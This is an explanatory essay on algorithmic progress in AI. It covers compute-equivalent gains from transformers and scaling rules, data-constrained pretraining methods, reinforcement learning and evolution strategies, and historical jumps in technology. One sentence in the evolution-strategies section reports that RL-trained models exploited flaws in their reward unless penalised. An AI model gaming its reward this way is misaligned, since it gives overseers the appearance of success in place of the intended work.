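The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a multiple of about 77. This fits reasonably well with earlier estimates. Ho's group had estimated that the transformer brought a 60-fold gain. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold, based on the original transformer paper, in which a transformer matched the best earlier system for translating English into French with less than a twentieth of the training compute.

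The later improvements to the transformer, by contrast, barely changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for a version with 2017-style components and 0.093 for the modern version. Even if that difference is real, the gain from the improvements would not quite double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations.

Gundlach and colleagues found that a second change, in how developers divide a training budget between model size and text, also becomes more valuable as compute grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the budget, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases both about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without running experiments, how much compute the older advice would waste if the Chinchilla formula is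 correct. The calculated gain from switching is only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, but 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. They acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers followed.

At the 2023 budget, the reconstructed gain is a factor of about 3,360. Switching from LSTMs to transformers trained on Kaplan's advice contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because these factors multiply, we calculate their shares of the gain from their logarithms. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two scale-dependent changes, the switch and the Chinchilla rule, together account for 88%.

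### How far can small experiments go?

The reconstruction explains most of the factor of 22,000 on a logarithmic scale, but its total is 6.5 times too small. Better data and tokens could account for a factor of about 5, if estimates from other papers are right. Gundlach and colleagues left both out of the total because they considered the estimates too uncertain.

The extrapolation is a more serious problem. No model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters, but the conclusion is about models thousands of times larger. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He points out that the dependence on scale could itself change as models grow. Kaplan's advice shows the risk, since it was wrong partly because his group drew it from models that were too small.

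The estimated total gain depends heavily on a difference of only 0.026 between the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues made that gap 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The formal margins of error on the exponents are much narrower than 25%, but they don't cover mistakes in how the researchers set up or tuned the networks.

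Tuning could matter a lot, because researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate in a similar way for both kinds of network, and they checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than the single-layer ones they used. But they split the text into pieces of only 128 tokens, and the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens. Extending that signal further back might have helped the LSTM, though longer pieces of text might have helped the transformer more.

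The 22,000 is uncertain, so coming close to it is only weak evidence for the reconstruction. Ho writes that his group's model treated every laboratory as having equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this kind of bias could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten. The total would then be around 2,200, and the reconstruction would be slightly too large instead of too small.

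Later estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests of ability into one scale and found somewhat higher efficiency gains than earlier work had. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, including training after pre-training. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls, which could happen much faster than progress at the frontier.

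Better data may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, better-chosen and machine-written training text. Ho adds that models improved in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only as compute grows can't easily explain that improvement.

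There is good evidence that transformers improve faster than LSTMs within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a 2021 study of speech models found the same pattern. The factor of 3,360 could easily be ten times too high or too low.

### Would limits on compute slow the search for better methods?

When a method's advantage grows with the compute budget, using more compute can look like algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series' efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so by that measure there is no progress.

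They conclude that if energy, chip supply or regulation limits compute, algorithmic progress may slow substantially too. They estimate that new algorithms brought perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from a decade of improvement in chips. They also infer that companies with large budgets have benefited far more from new algorithms than everyone else.

Sanderson and colleagues give more weight to the gains that don't need scale. They agree that restrictions on hardware can slow progress but argue that these cannot stop all of it, since some improvements help models of any size. To test this, they trained small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with various changes. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain from each:

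| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescaling internal values) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token refers to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They classify the first three rows as independent of compute because the changes helped at both sizes. But the combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it kept falling at that rate, the changes would help a large model little. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped training well before the models had finished improving.

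The last two rows are hard to interpret. On the larger model, both methods reached a lower error than the unmodified version in the same number of steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, not 0.93 and 0.96. Sparse attention may already have passed its crossover point at 110 million parameters.

Sanderson and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained in 2024 despite American restrictions on chip exports. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for a Meta model of similar ability. The comparison is rough because the companies used different data and hardware, but it does show that the restrictions had not kept DeepSeek far from the frontier. However, DeepSeek's most important methods, including its mixture of experts, are ones that Josephson, a member of Sanderson's team, says work best at scale. DeepSeek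 had less compute than its American rivals but still enough to benefit from these methods.

So the two groups agree that limits on compute would slow progress without ending it, and disagree mainly about how much would remain. Forethought gives figures based on an earlier version of Gundlach's results that extrapolated to larger budgets. From 2017 to 2025, algorithms improved by a factor of 21,400 for developers whose budgets grew along with the largest ones, but by only 155 for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the 155 came from the switch to transformers.

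Forethought draws two conclusions for policy. First, a legal limit on the size of training runs would work better than people had thought. One proposal for a limit of 10²⁴ operations assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, which would soon make the limit useless unless governments also restricted research. If most of that fall depended on larger budgets, the limit would last longer. Second, letting compute grow while holding back algorithms would probably fail, because at today's budgets even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice.

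Such methods are harder to find on a small budget, because a method tested below its crossover point looks like a failure. Josephson thinks this gives large companies an advantage in research as well as in training. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, which could be enough to reveal a method that an outside researcher would have dropped.

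All these arguments assume that researchers would look for the same kinds of method on a fixed budget as on a growing one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) question this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They consider an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms help only until A equals T, and capability then stops at T². In this model, even AI systems that did brilliant research would gain little more without more compute.

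But they also suggest that the best-known improvements may need so much compute partly because budgets were growing, which led people to find methods that suit large budgets. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that made the most of a budget they would soon outgrow. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look, as some university laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that research follows incentives. If this explanation is right, people could achieve more with a fixed amount of compute than the past record suggests.

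Computer chess offers some support. The best-known neural networks of the time needed special chips, but programmers who wanted one that could run on an ordinary processor developed NNUE. Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms made training a model to GPT-2's level 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026. That is a speedup of about 2.5 times a year for a model that is small by current standards, well above the 1.5 times a year they quote from Gundlach's work for small budgets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because training time also depends on how well the software uses the chips.

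## Which set-aside methods is AI research reopening now?

Compute was the scarce input in chess, vision and radio, but language-model pre-training is increasingly limited by text, because the supply of text grows much more slowly than compute. Methods that use a lot of computing to learn a little more from each page are therefore more likely to be worthwhile now than a few years ago. Researchers have also returned to two old ways of improving a model after pre-training, reinforcement learning on final answers and evolution strategies.

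### Many passes over the same text

Kim and colleagues put no limit on compute in their experiments with 200 million tokens of web text. Most of their models had 300 million parameters, 30 times as many as the Chinchilla rule suggests for so little text.

The standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually failed because the model memorised the text. Making the model ten times larger cut the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75, equivalent on average to choosing among about 43 (e^3.75) equally likely tokens.

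Next they increased the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero, which makes memorising harder. Developers usually set the strength to 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. Once they had also retuned the number of passes and the size of the training steps, larger models always did better. The loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so the loss of a single model would fall towards 3.43, but not below it, as the model grew.

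They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random parameters and picks up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already beat the floor for a single model of any size. Ensembles work better when each model overfits a little, so the team trained each one with more passes over the data and less weight decay.

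| Recipe | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best result | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 (estimated floor) |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 (estimated floor) |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 (estimated floor) |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 (estimated floor) |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure depends on extrapolating twice, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, training all five took around 10²⁰ operations, about 10,000 times as many as the Chinchilla rule prescribes for the same text.

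An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much computing to run as a single model. Distillation avoids most of that computing. The ensemble generates new text, and a single small model, called the student, trains on a mixture of the new text and the original training text. An ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32, and a student one-eighth its size reached 3.36. The best ordinary model of the student's size had a loss of 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model.

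Language-model researchers used both strong regularisation (measures against overfitting) and ensembles when they worked with small collections of text, and the AlexNet team averaged the predictions of seven networks in 2012. Ensembles became rare for large language models because training five models takes five times the compute of training one. Raising weight decay, a form of regularisation, takes no extra compute, but developers kept it low because a model that sees each text only once hardly overfits.

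Better technique is now reducing the computation that ensembles need. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes through the data. Before each new copy, they raised the size of the training steps, which pushed the model towards a different solution. After a warm-up period, each copy also learned from the one before. Averaging these copies matched eight separately trained models with 56 passes in total instead of 256.

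All of this research used far less text than leading developers do. Kim and colleagues found about the same saving when they tested their recipes on up to 1.6 billion tokens, but large models train on trillions. They also tested a more practical case, further training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. Part of the gain came from better training settings that the 73-billion-token run did not use.

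### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens, whereas a standard language model learns to predict the next token. In training, the program picks a random fraction between zero and one, hides that share of the tokens, and trains the network to predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills in some of them in each of several rounds.

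Diffusion language models take more computing to train than standard models for two reasons. A standard model gets a training signal from every token it reads, while a diffusion model gets one only from the hidden tokens, which are about half of the total on average. A diffusion model also has to learn to predict tokens in any order, which is harder than predicting them from left to right. Earlier studies found that, with a single pass over plentiful text, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, call this demand for compute the main obstacle to wider use.

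The disadvantage can become an advantage when the model trains on the same text repeatedly. A passage of L tokens has 2^L possible patterns of gaps, so a diffusion model has different gaps to fill on each pass, much as Cireşan's networks got freshly distorted digits. A standard model repeats the same predictions every time. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best standard model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and longer training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

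In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover with more text. They trained a diffusion model and a standard model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The diffusion model overtook the standard one on programming tests. They estimate that a diffusion model can learn as much from a given amount of text as a standard model learns from three times that amount, but needs over 100 times the training compute to reach its full potential.

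Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the crossover point, in which doubling the amount of text multiplies the compute needed by about 4.5. By this formula, 10 billion tokens would require around 10²⁴ operations. Ni's models reached their crossover with less than 2 × 10²² operations, though this was measured by test scores instead of loss and against a standard model of the same size. The formula is therefore a poor guide to when a developer with a large collection of text should switch.

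A bigger problem is that both teams used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with models of 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
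|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the advantage of diffusion disappeared. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so diffusion's 3.48 doesn't show that it was worse. Xu and colleagues call diffusion and the standard models comparable, and conclude that weak regularisation of the standard models largely explains the earlier gap.

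Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens, repeated 120 times. On six tests, the standard model averaged 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. A standard model trained with randomly hidden input tokens scored 48.0%, so hiding tokens accounted for nearly all of diffusion's benefit. But a standard model with stronger weight decay scored 50.0%, and one with dropout, which AlexNet had used in 2012, scored 51.3%.

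The evidence on dropout is mixed. Ni and colleagues found it helped a standard model with a billion parameters but did not close the gap with diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no benefit from it, though they applied it only to the attention operation, where Gao's group also found it did little for test scores. Diffusion may still have some advantage at larger sizes, but the 2025 results don't show that it beats a well-regularised standard model.

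In *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation*, Noël (2026) speculates that left-to-right training is another human habit that methods using more compute will replace, in line with Sutton's essay. The newer comparisons make that less likely, because an old, simple remedy for overfitting did about as well.

Wang, He and colleagues (October 2026) questioned the 16-fold compute gap in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 models with plentiful text. The old scoring method, which tests a diffusion model on random token orders it never uses when it writes, gave a 17.8-fold gap at 10²⁰ operations. When they scored the same models on the order those models use, the gap fell to 12.8-fold.

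Changes to the models reduced the gap further. In block diffusion, the model writes one block of tokens after another from left to right and fills in missing tokens only within the current block. With blocks of 32 tokens, the gap was 9.6. Giving the finished text and the current block to separate parts of the network cut it to 7.8, and blocks of four tokens cut it to 3.0. With blocks of one token, the model would be a standard one, so part of this progress comes from making diffusion models more like standard models. Small blocks may lose some of the variety that helps when text is scarce.

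Companies already use diffusion language models, but mainly for their speed. A standard model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A diffusion model can use that idle capacity to write several tokens at once. Wang and colleagues cite commercial systems that reportedly produce up to ten times as much output per second. Developers have trained diffusion models with as many as 100 billion parameters. The evidence that diffusion models learn more from scarce text still comes only from laboratory experiments.

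### Other uses for spare compute

A developer with too little text could also keep the standard model and vary its training tasks. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, the loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes through the data, then rose steadily. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, and having the model read half of the passages backwards lowered it to 3.910. Having the model sometimes predict a token a few places ahead, instead of the next one, lowered it to 3.870. The best combination of the three reached 3.805.

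But Chen's team used a weight decay of only 0.033, while Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best for a model of that size. Much of the gain may therefore come from making up for weak regularisation, as with diffusion. Xu and colleagues tested a similar method on top of strong weight decay, training the model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. The loss fell by 0.006 for their smallest model and about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, a real but small gain for the extra compute.

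Pre-pretraining uses the spare compute to train a model on artificial sequences before it sees any real text. A computer can produce these sequences without limit, for example as nested brackets or the changing patterns of a grid of cells, and researchers hope the model will learn from them to track structure. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that this never beat using the same compute on natural text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

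When the artificial stage was added to the normal training instead of replacing part of it, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. Stern's group also reproduced an earlier success in which training on grid patterns improved a model's predictions by 5.4%. Most of that gain disappeared once they chose better random starting values for the parameters, because the ordinary model improved more than the one trained on grid patterns. The models also lost most of what they had learned from the artificial sequences once training moved on to real text.

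Rewriting the text has worked better. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had an existing model with 8 billion parameters rephrase each document up to 32 times. Training on the originals and the rephrased versions together was worth 1.48 times as much text. Inserting explanations that connect each part of a document to the next was worth 1.80 times as much. But the model that did the rewriting had learned from vastly more than 200 million tokens, and some of its knowledge may have passed into the new text. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described training its large model Kimi K2 partly on rephrased text.

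Scarce text can also weaken the case for methods that developers adopted to save compute, such as mixture-of-experts models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that these models overfit more to repeated text than ordinary models do.

The experiments in that 2026 paper also show that a high dropout rate greatly reduces the damage from extreme repetition but hurts when there is little repetition. In Ni and colleagues' tests with a billion tokens, a standard mixture-of-experts model did worse than an ordinary model using the same compute per token.

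### Learning from final answers

After pre-training, developers can improve a model with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete solution, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes every token of a correct solution more likely. Ronald Williams published a version of the basic method for neural networks in 1992.

The objection was that each attempt takes a lot of computation and teaches the model little. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token needs about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 10,000-token solution. The solution is then marked only right or wrong, with no sign of which steps mattered. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists the same problems: the method needs many attempts, and its estimates of how to change the parameters are very noisy when the reward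 comes only at the end.

One alternative to judging only the final answer was to judge every step. In 2023 OpenAI researchers collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in mathematical solutions. A checker trained on these judgements identified correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained from its large pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3. The training rewarded correct final answers and the right format, but not individual steps. It raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, because longer reasoning earned more rewards. DeepSeek then added some training on written examples to make the reasoning easier to read, and released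 the result as R1.

A better technique removed part of the cost. Earlier methods usually trained a second large network to predict the reward. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. Each answer gets the score

(r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training raises or lowers the probability of their tokens accordingly.

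Like other reinforcement learning, the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and that ability came from the compute used in pre-training. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what it had used for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek also tried the method on a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 47% on the same competition. A model of that size trained instead on solutions written by R1 reached 72.6%.

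Another objection to long reasoning is the amount of computing each answer takes. A 10,000-token solution takes at least 20 times as much computing to write as a 500-token one, and no technique has eliminated that difference. Developers accept it because the answers are better. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. Reasoning models therefore use more computing when they answer, the opposite of Stockfish's NNUE. They do so by writing text, whereas recurrent and looped models can do extra computing without writing anything.

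Of the methods in this section, outcome-based reinforcement learning has the clearest record of use in leading models. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, and other large developers now sell reasoning models, though most disclose less about how they train them. The share of compute spent on training after pre-training has also grown. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that this stage used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training for its model V3.2.

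### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1970s, improve a model without backpropagation. The program makes many copies of the model and adds small random changes to the parameters of each. It tests all the copies, then moves the original towards the changes that did well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Here θ stands for the parameters, εₙ for the random changes in copy *n*, Zₙ for how far that copy's reward was above or below average, N for the number of copies and α for the step size.

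Searching billions of parameters through random changes was thought to take too much computing. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every parameter in one backward pass, while testing a randomly changed copy of the network gives a single number for all the changes together. A 2019 analysis found that the difficulty of this kind of search grows with the square of the number of parameters. Earlier teams had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million parameters.

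Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
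| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Cheaper computing helped, but the fall in the number of copies needed mattered much more. Running 30 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight times as many operations per token as running 10,000 copies of a 3-million-parameter network. If the larger model had also needed 10,000 copies, it would have taken around 2,700 times as many. Qiu and colleagues call the fall counterintuitive. A likely reason for it is that they started from pre-trained models, which already have most of the skills needed for the puzzle, while the earlier teams mostly trained networks from scratch.

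Memory was an obstacle too. At two bytes per number, the random changes for 30 copies of the largest model would fill about 480 gigabytes. The program stores only the random seed for each copy and recreates the changes when it needs them. It also needs no memory for a backward run.

Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution strategies run, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour their method. They also found that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless a penalty was added, while those trained with evolution strategies did not. But Countdown is a narrow test with short answers, and evolution strategies' lead over reinforcement learning was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 3-billion one. Evolution strategies are still a research method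 for language models, and reinforcement learning remains the usual choice for commercial models.

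## When does a reopened choice cause a sudden jump in capability?

A crossover can speed up progress without causing a jump. The two invented methods from earlier cross at about 10¹⁵ operations, with exponents of 0.05 for the old method and 0.07 for the new one. If budgets double every year and everyone switches exactly at the crossover, the error falls by 3.4% a year before the switch and by 4.7% a year after it. Both methods give the same error at the crossover, so the error starts to fall faster there but doesn't suddenly drop.

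It would drop if people switched late. Ten years after the crossover, budgets are 1,024 times as large, and the old method would need 16 times as much compute to match the new one. That is four doublings, so people who switch then get four years of progress at once. With these exponents, the jump is always (0.07 − 0.05)/0.05 = 0.4 times the delay, however fast budgets grow. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and transformers give almost the same fraction. A jump of ten years would therefore require switching 25 years after the crossover. Gallager's codes went unused for about thirty years, but for much of that time no receiver could have run them.

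### What else can cause a jump

A compute surplus can produce a larger jump. Suppose a field's programs can use only one processor at a time, although every computer has 32. Processors double in speed every two years, and the programs improve in step. Then somebody gets an old method to work on all 32 processors. A 32-fold increase in usable compute is five doublings, so the field gets ten years of progress in a day. If the revived method gets only half as much out of each operation, the gain is four doublings, or eight years of progress.

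The same surplus equals fewer years of growth where compute budgets grow quickly. Pre-training compute has been quadrupling every year, so a 32-fold surplus equals only two and a half years of growth, though the gain in capability may be just as large.

Jumps also happen when a technology is useful only above some threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But the first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. For years they became faster and flew farther without affecting the Atlantic record. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the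 fastest liner.

Software can behave the same way. Suppose a program must get 100 steps right in a row and can't correct its mistakes. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes 0.6% of its tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Its reliability may have improved steadily for years, but customers who pay only for finished work would see it become useful suddenly.

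A sudden rise in spending may also cause a jump in capability. Over about a thousand years, explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best earlier explosives. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. But nuclear weapons also used a new source of energy and needed a critical mass of material, so it is unclear how much of the jump the extra spending caused.

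In AI, a promising method could itself set off a rise in spending. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile, and noted that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. That correlation doesn't establish that better algorithms caused the spending. Spending is also unlikely to rise by several factors of ten overnight. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects investors who are unsure of their returns to invest in steps, releasing a product and seeing what it earns before they pay for a bigger one.

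### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, tried to count jumps in 38 trends, such as the longest bridge span and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. The researchers used the previous data point and the earlier rate of progress to calculate how many years early each new point came. In their example, progress had been two units a year and the last figure, from five years ago, was 600 units, so a new figure of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted discontinuities of ten years or more, and called one "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

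AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities from 63 events, and 39 of them equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both that large and robust. These included the first nonstop transatlantic flight in 1919, at 351 years for the speed of carrying a military payload, and nuclear weapons, at about 7,000 years. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed jumpy, so the share among all technologies is probably lower.

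The results also depend on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth followed a hyperbola, which seemed to fit the data on warships better.

The calculation counts a step as a discontinuity only if it goes beyond the field's old trend. If a field sets no records for ten years and a set-aside method then returns it to that trend in one step, the calculation shows no discontinuity, because it allows for the ten years.

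AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The only jump that stood out was one of four years in 2008, when the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists also jumped, without new hardware, but by about 120 points less, which is roughly what the average program on the Swedish list gained. So part of the Swedish jump came from the testers upgrading their computers in one step.

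These ratings can't show whether full-width search or neural evaluation caused a jump, because they start in 1984, after full-width search came back, and end in 2018, before Stockfish adopted NNUE. NNUE's gain of about 100 points was probably equal to two or three years of progress, since by Hippke's figures Stockfish was gaining roughly 35 to 50 points a year in that period.

### AlexNet and AlphaGo

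AlexNet, which many people remember as a sudden break, was about three years ahead of the earlier trend in ImageNet error rates. The competition's best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses an error rate of 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012, the result without extra training images. That drop of 9.4 points in one year equals 3.9 years of progress at the previous year's rate of 2.4 points. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the error makes AlexNet four years early, and using the reciprocal makes it six.

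With the team's best result, 15.3%, the figures rise only to about three, five and seven years. But the earlier rate comes from only two competitions, so a better or worse winner in 2011 would have changed all of these numbers a lot.

AI Impacts did not include Go among its 38 trends, but *Discontinuous Progress* quotes a list of the group's research ideas that calls recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check.

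Handicap games against professionals allow a rough test of whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump. MoGo won with nine stones in 2008, and a program called Zen won with four in 2012, a gain of five stones in four years. Programs then made little visible progress until AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol without a handicap in 2016. That gain of four stones in four years is no faster than before, so by AI Impacts' method there was no discontinuity. Compared with other programs of its day, AlphaGo was about three years ahead. Lee was also stronger than the earlier opponents, which might add a year or two. This estimate is based on a handful of games and is not adjusted for AlphaGo's much larger computers.

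Neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo seems to have been a ten-year jump, though both surprised people. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines whether AI that matches people at most tasks would arrive in a jump. It starts from the low rate of jumps in other technologies and finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, but does not rule them out.

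### Would a pause in AI training cause a jump?

A pause in AI training might create a surplus of compute, because hardware would keep improving. Developers could then train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. Jeffrey Heninger describes this worry in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), using an imaginary five-year ban. Society would have less time to get used to each new level of AI, and safety researchers would have less time to study it, than if progress had been steady.

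The size of the jump depends on who keeps buying chips while training is paused. Suppose that training stops for five years and that the computing a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years. A developer who then spends the same as before gets 5.7 times as much compute. If pre-training compute had been quadrupling every year before the pause, that increase would have taken only 1.25 years, and five years would have brought a 1,024-fold increase. To catch up at once, the developer would have to spend 180 times as much as before. A large jump therefore requires a stock of chips that kept growing through the pause.

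Heninger doubts that the stock of chips would grow as usual during a ban on AI progress. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for Google's own AI chips, so a ban would leave chip makers with fewer customers and less reason to improve their products. Investors and skilled workers would also move to other fields, and the workers would be slow to return.

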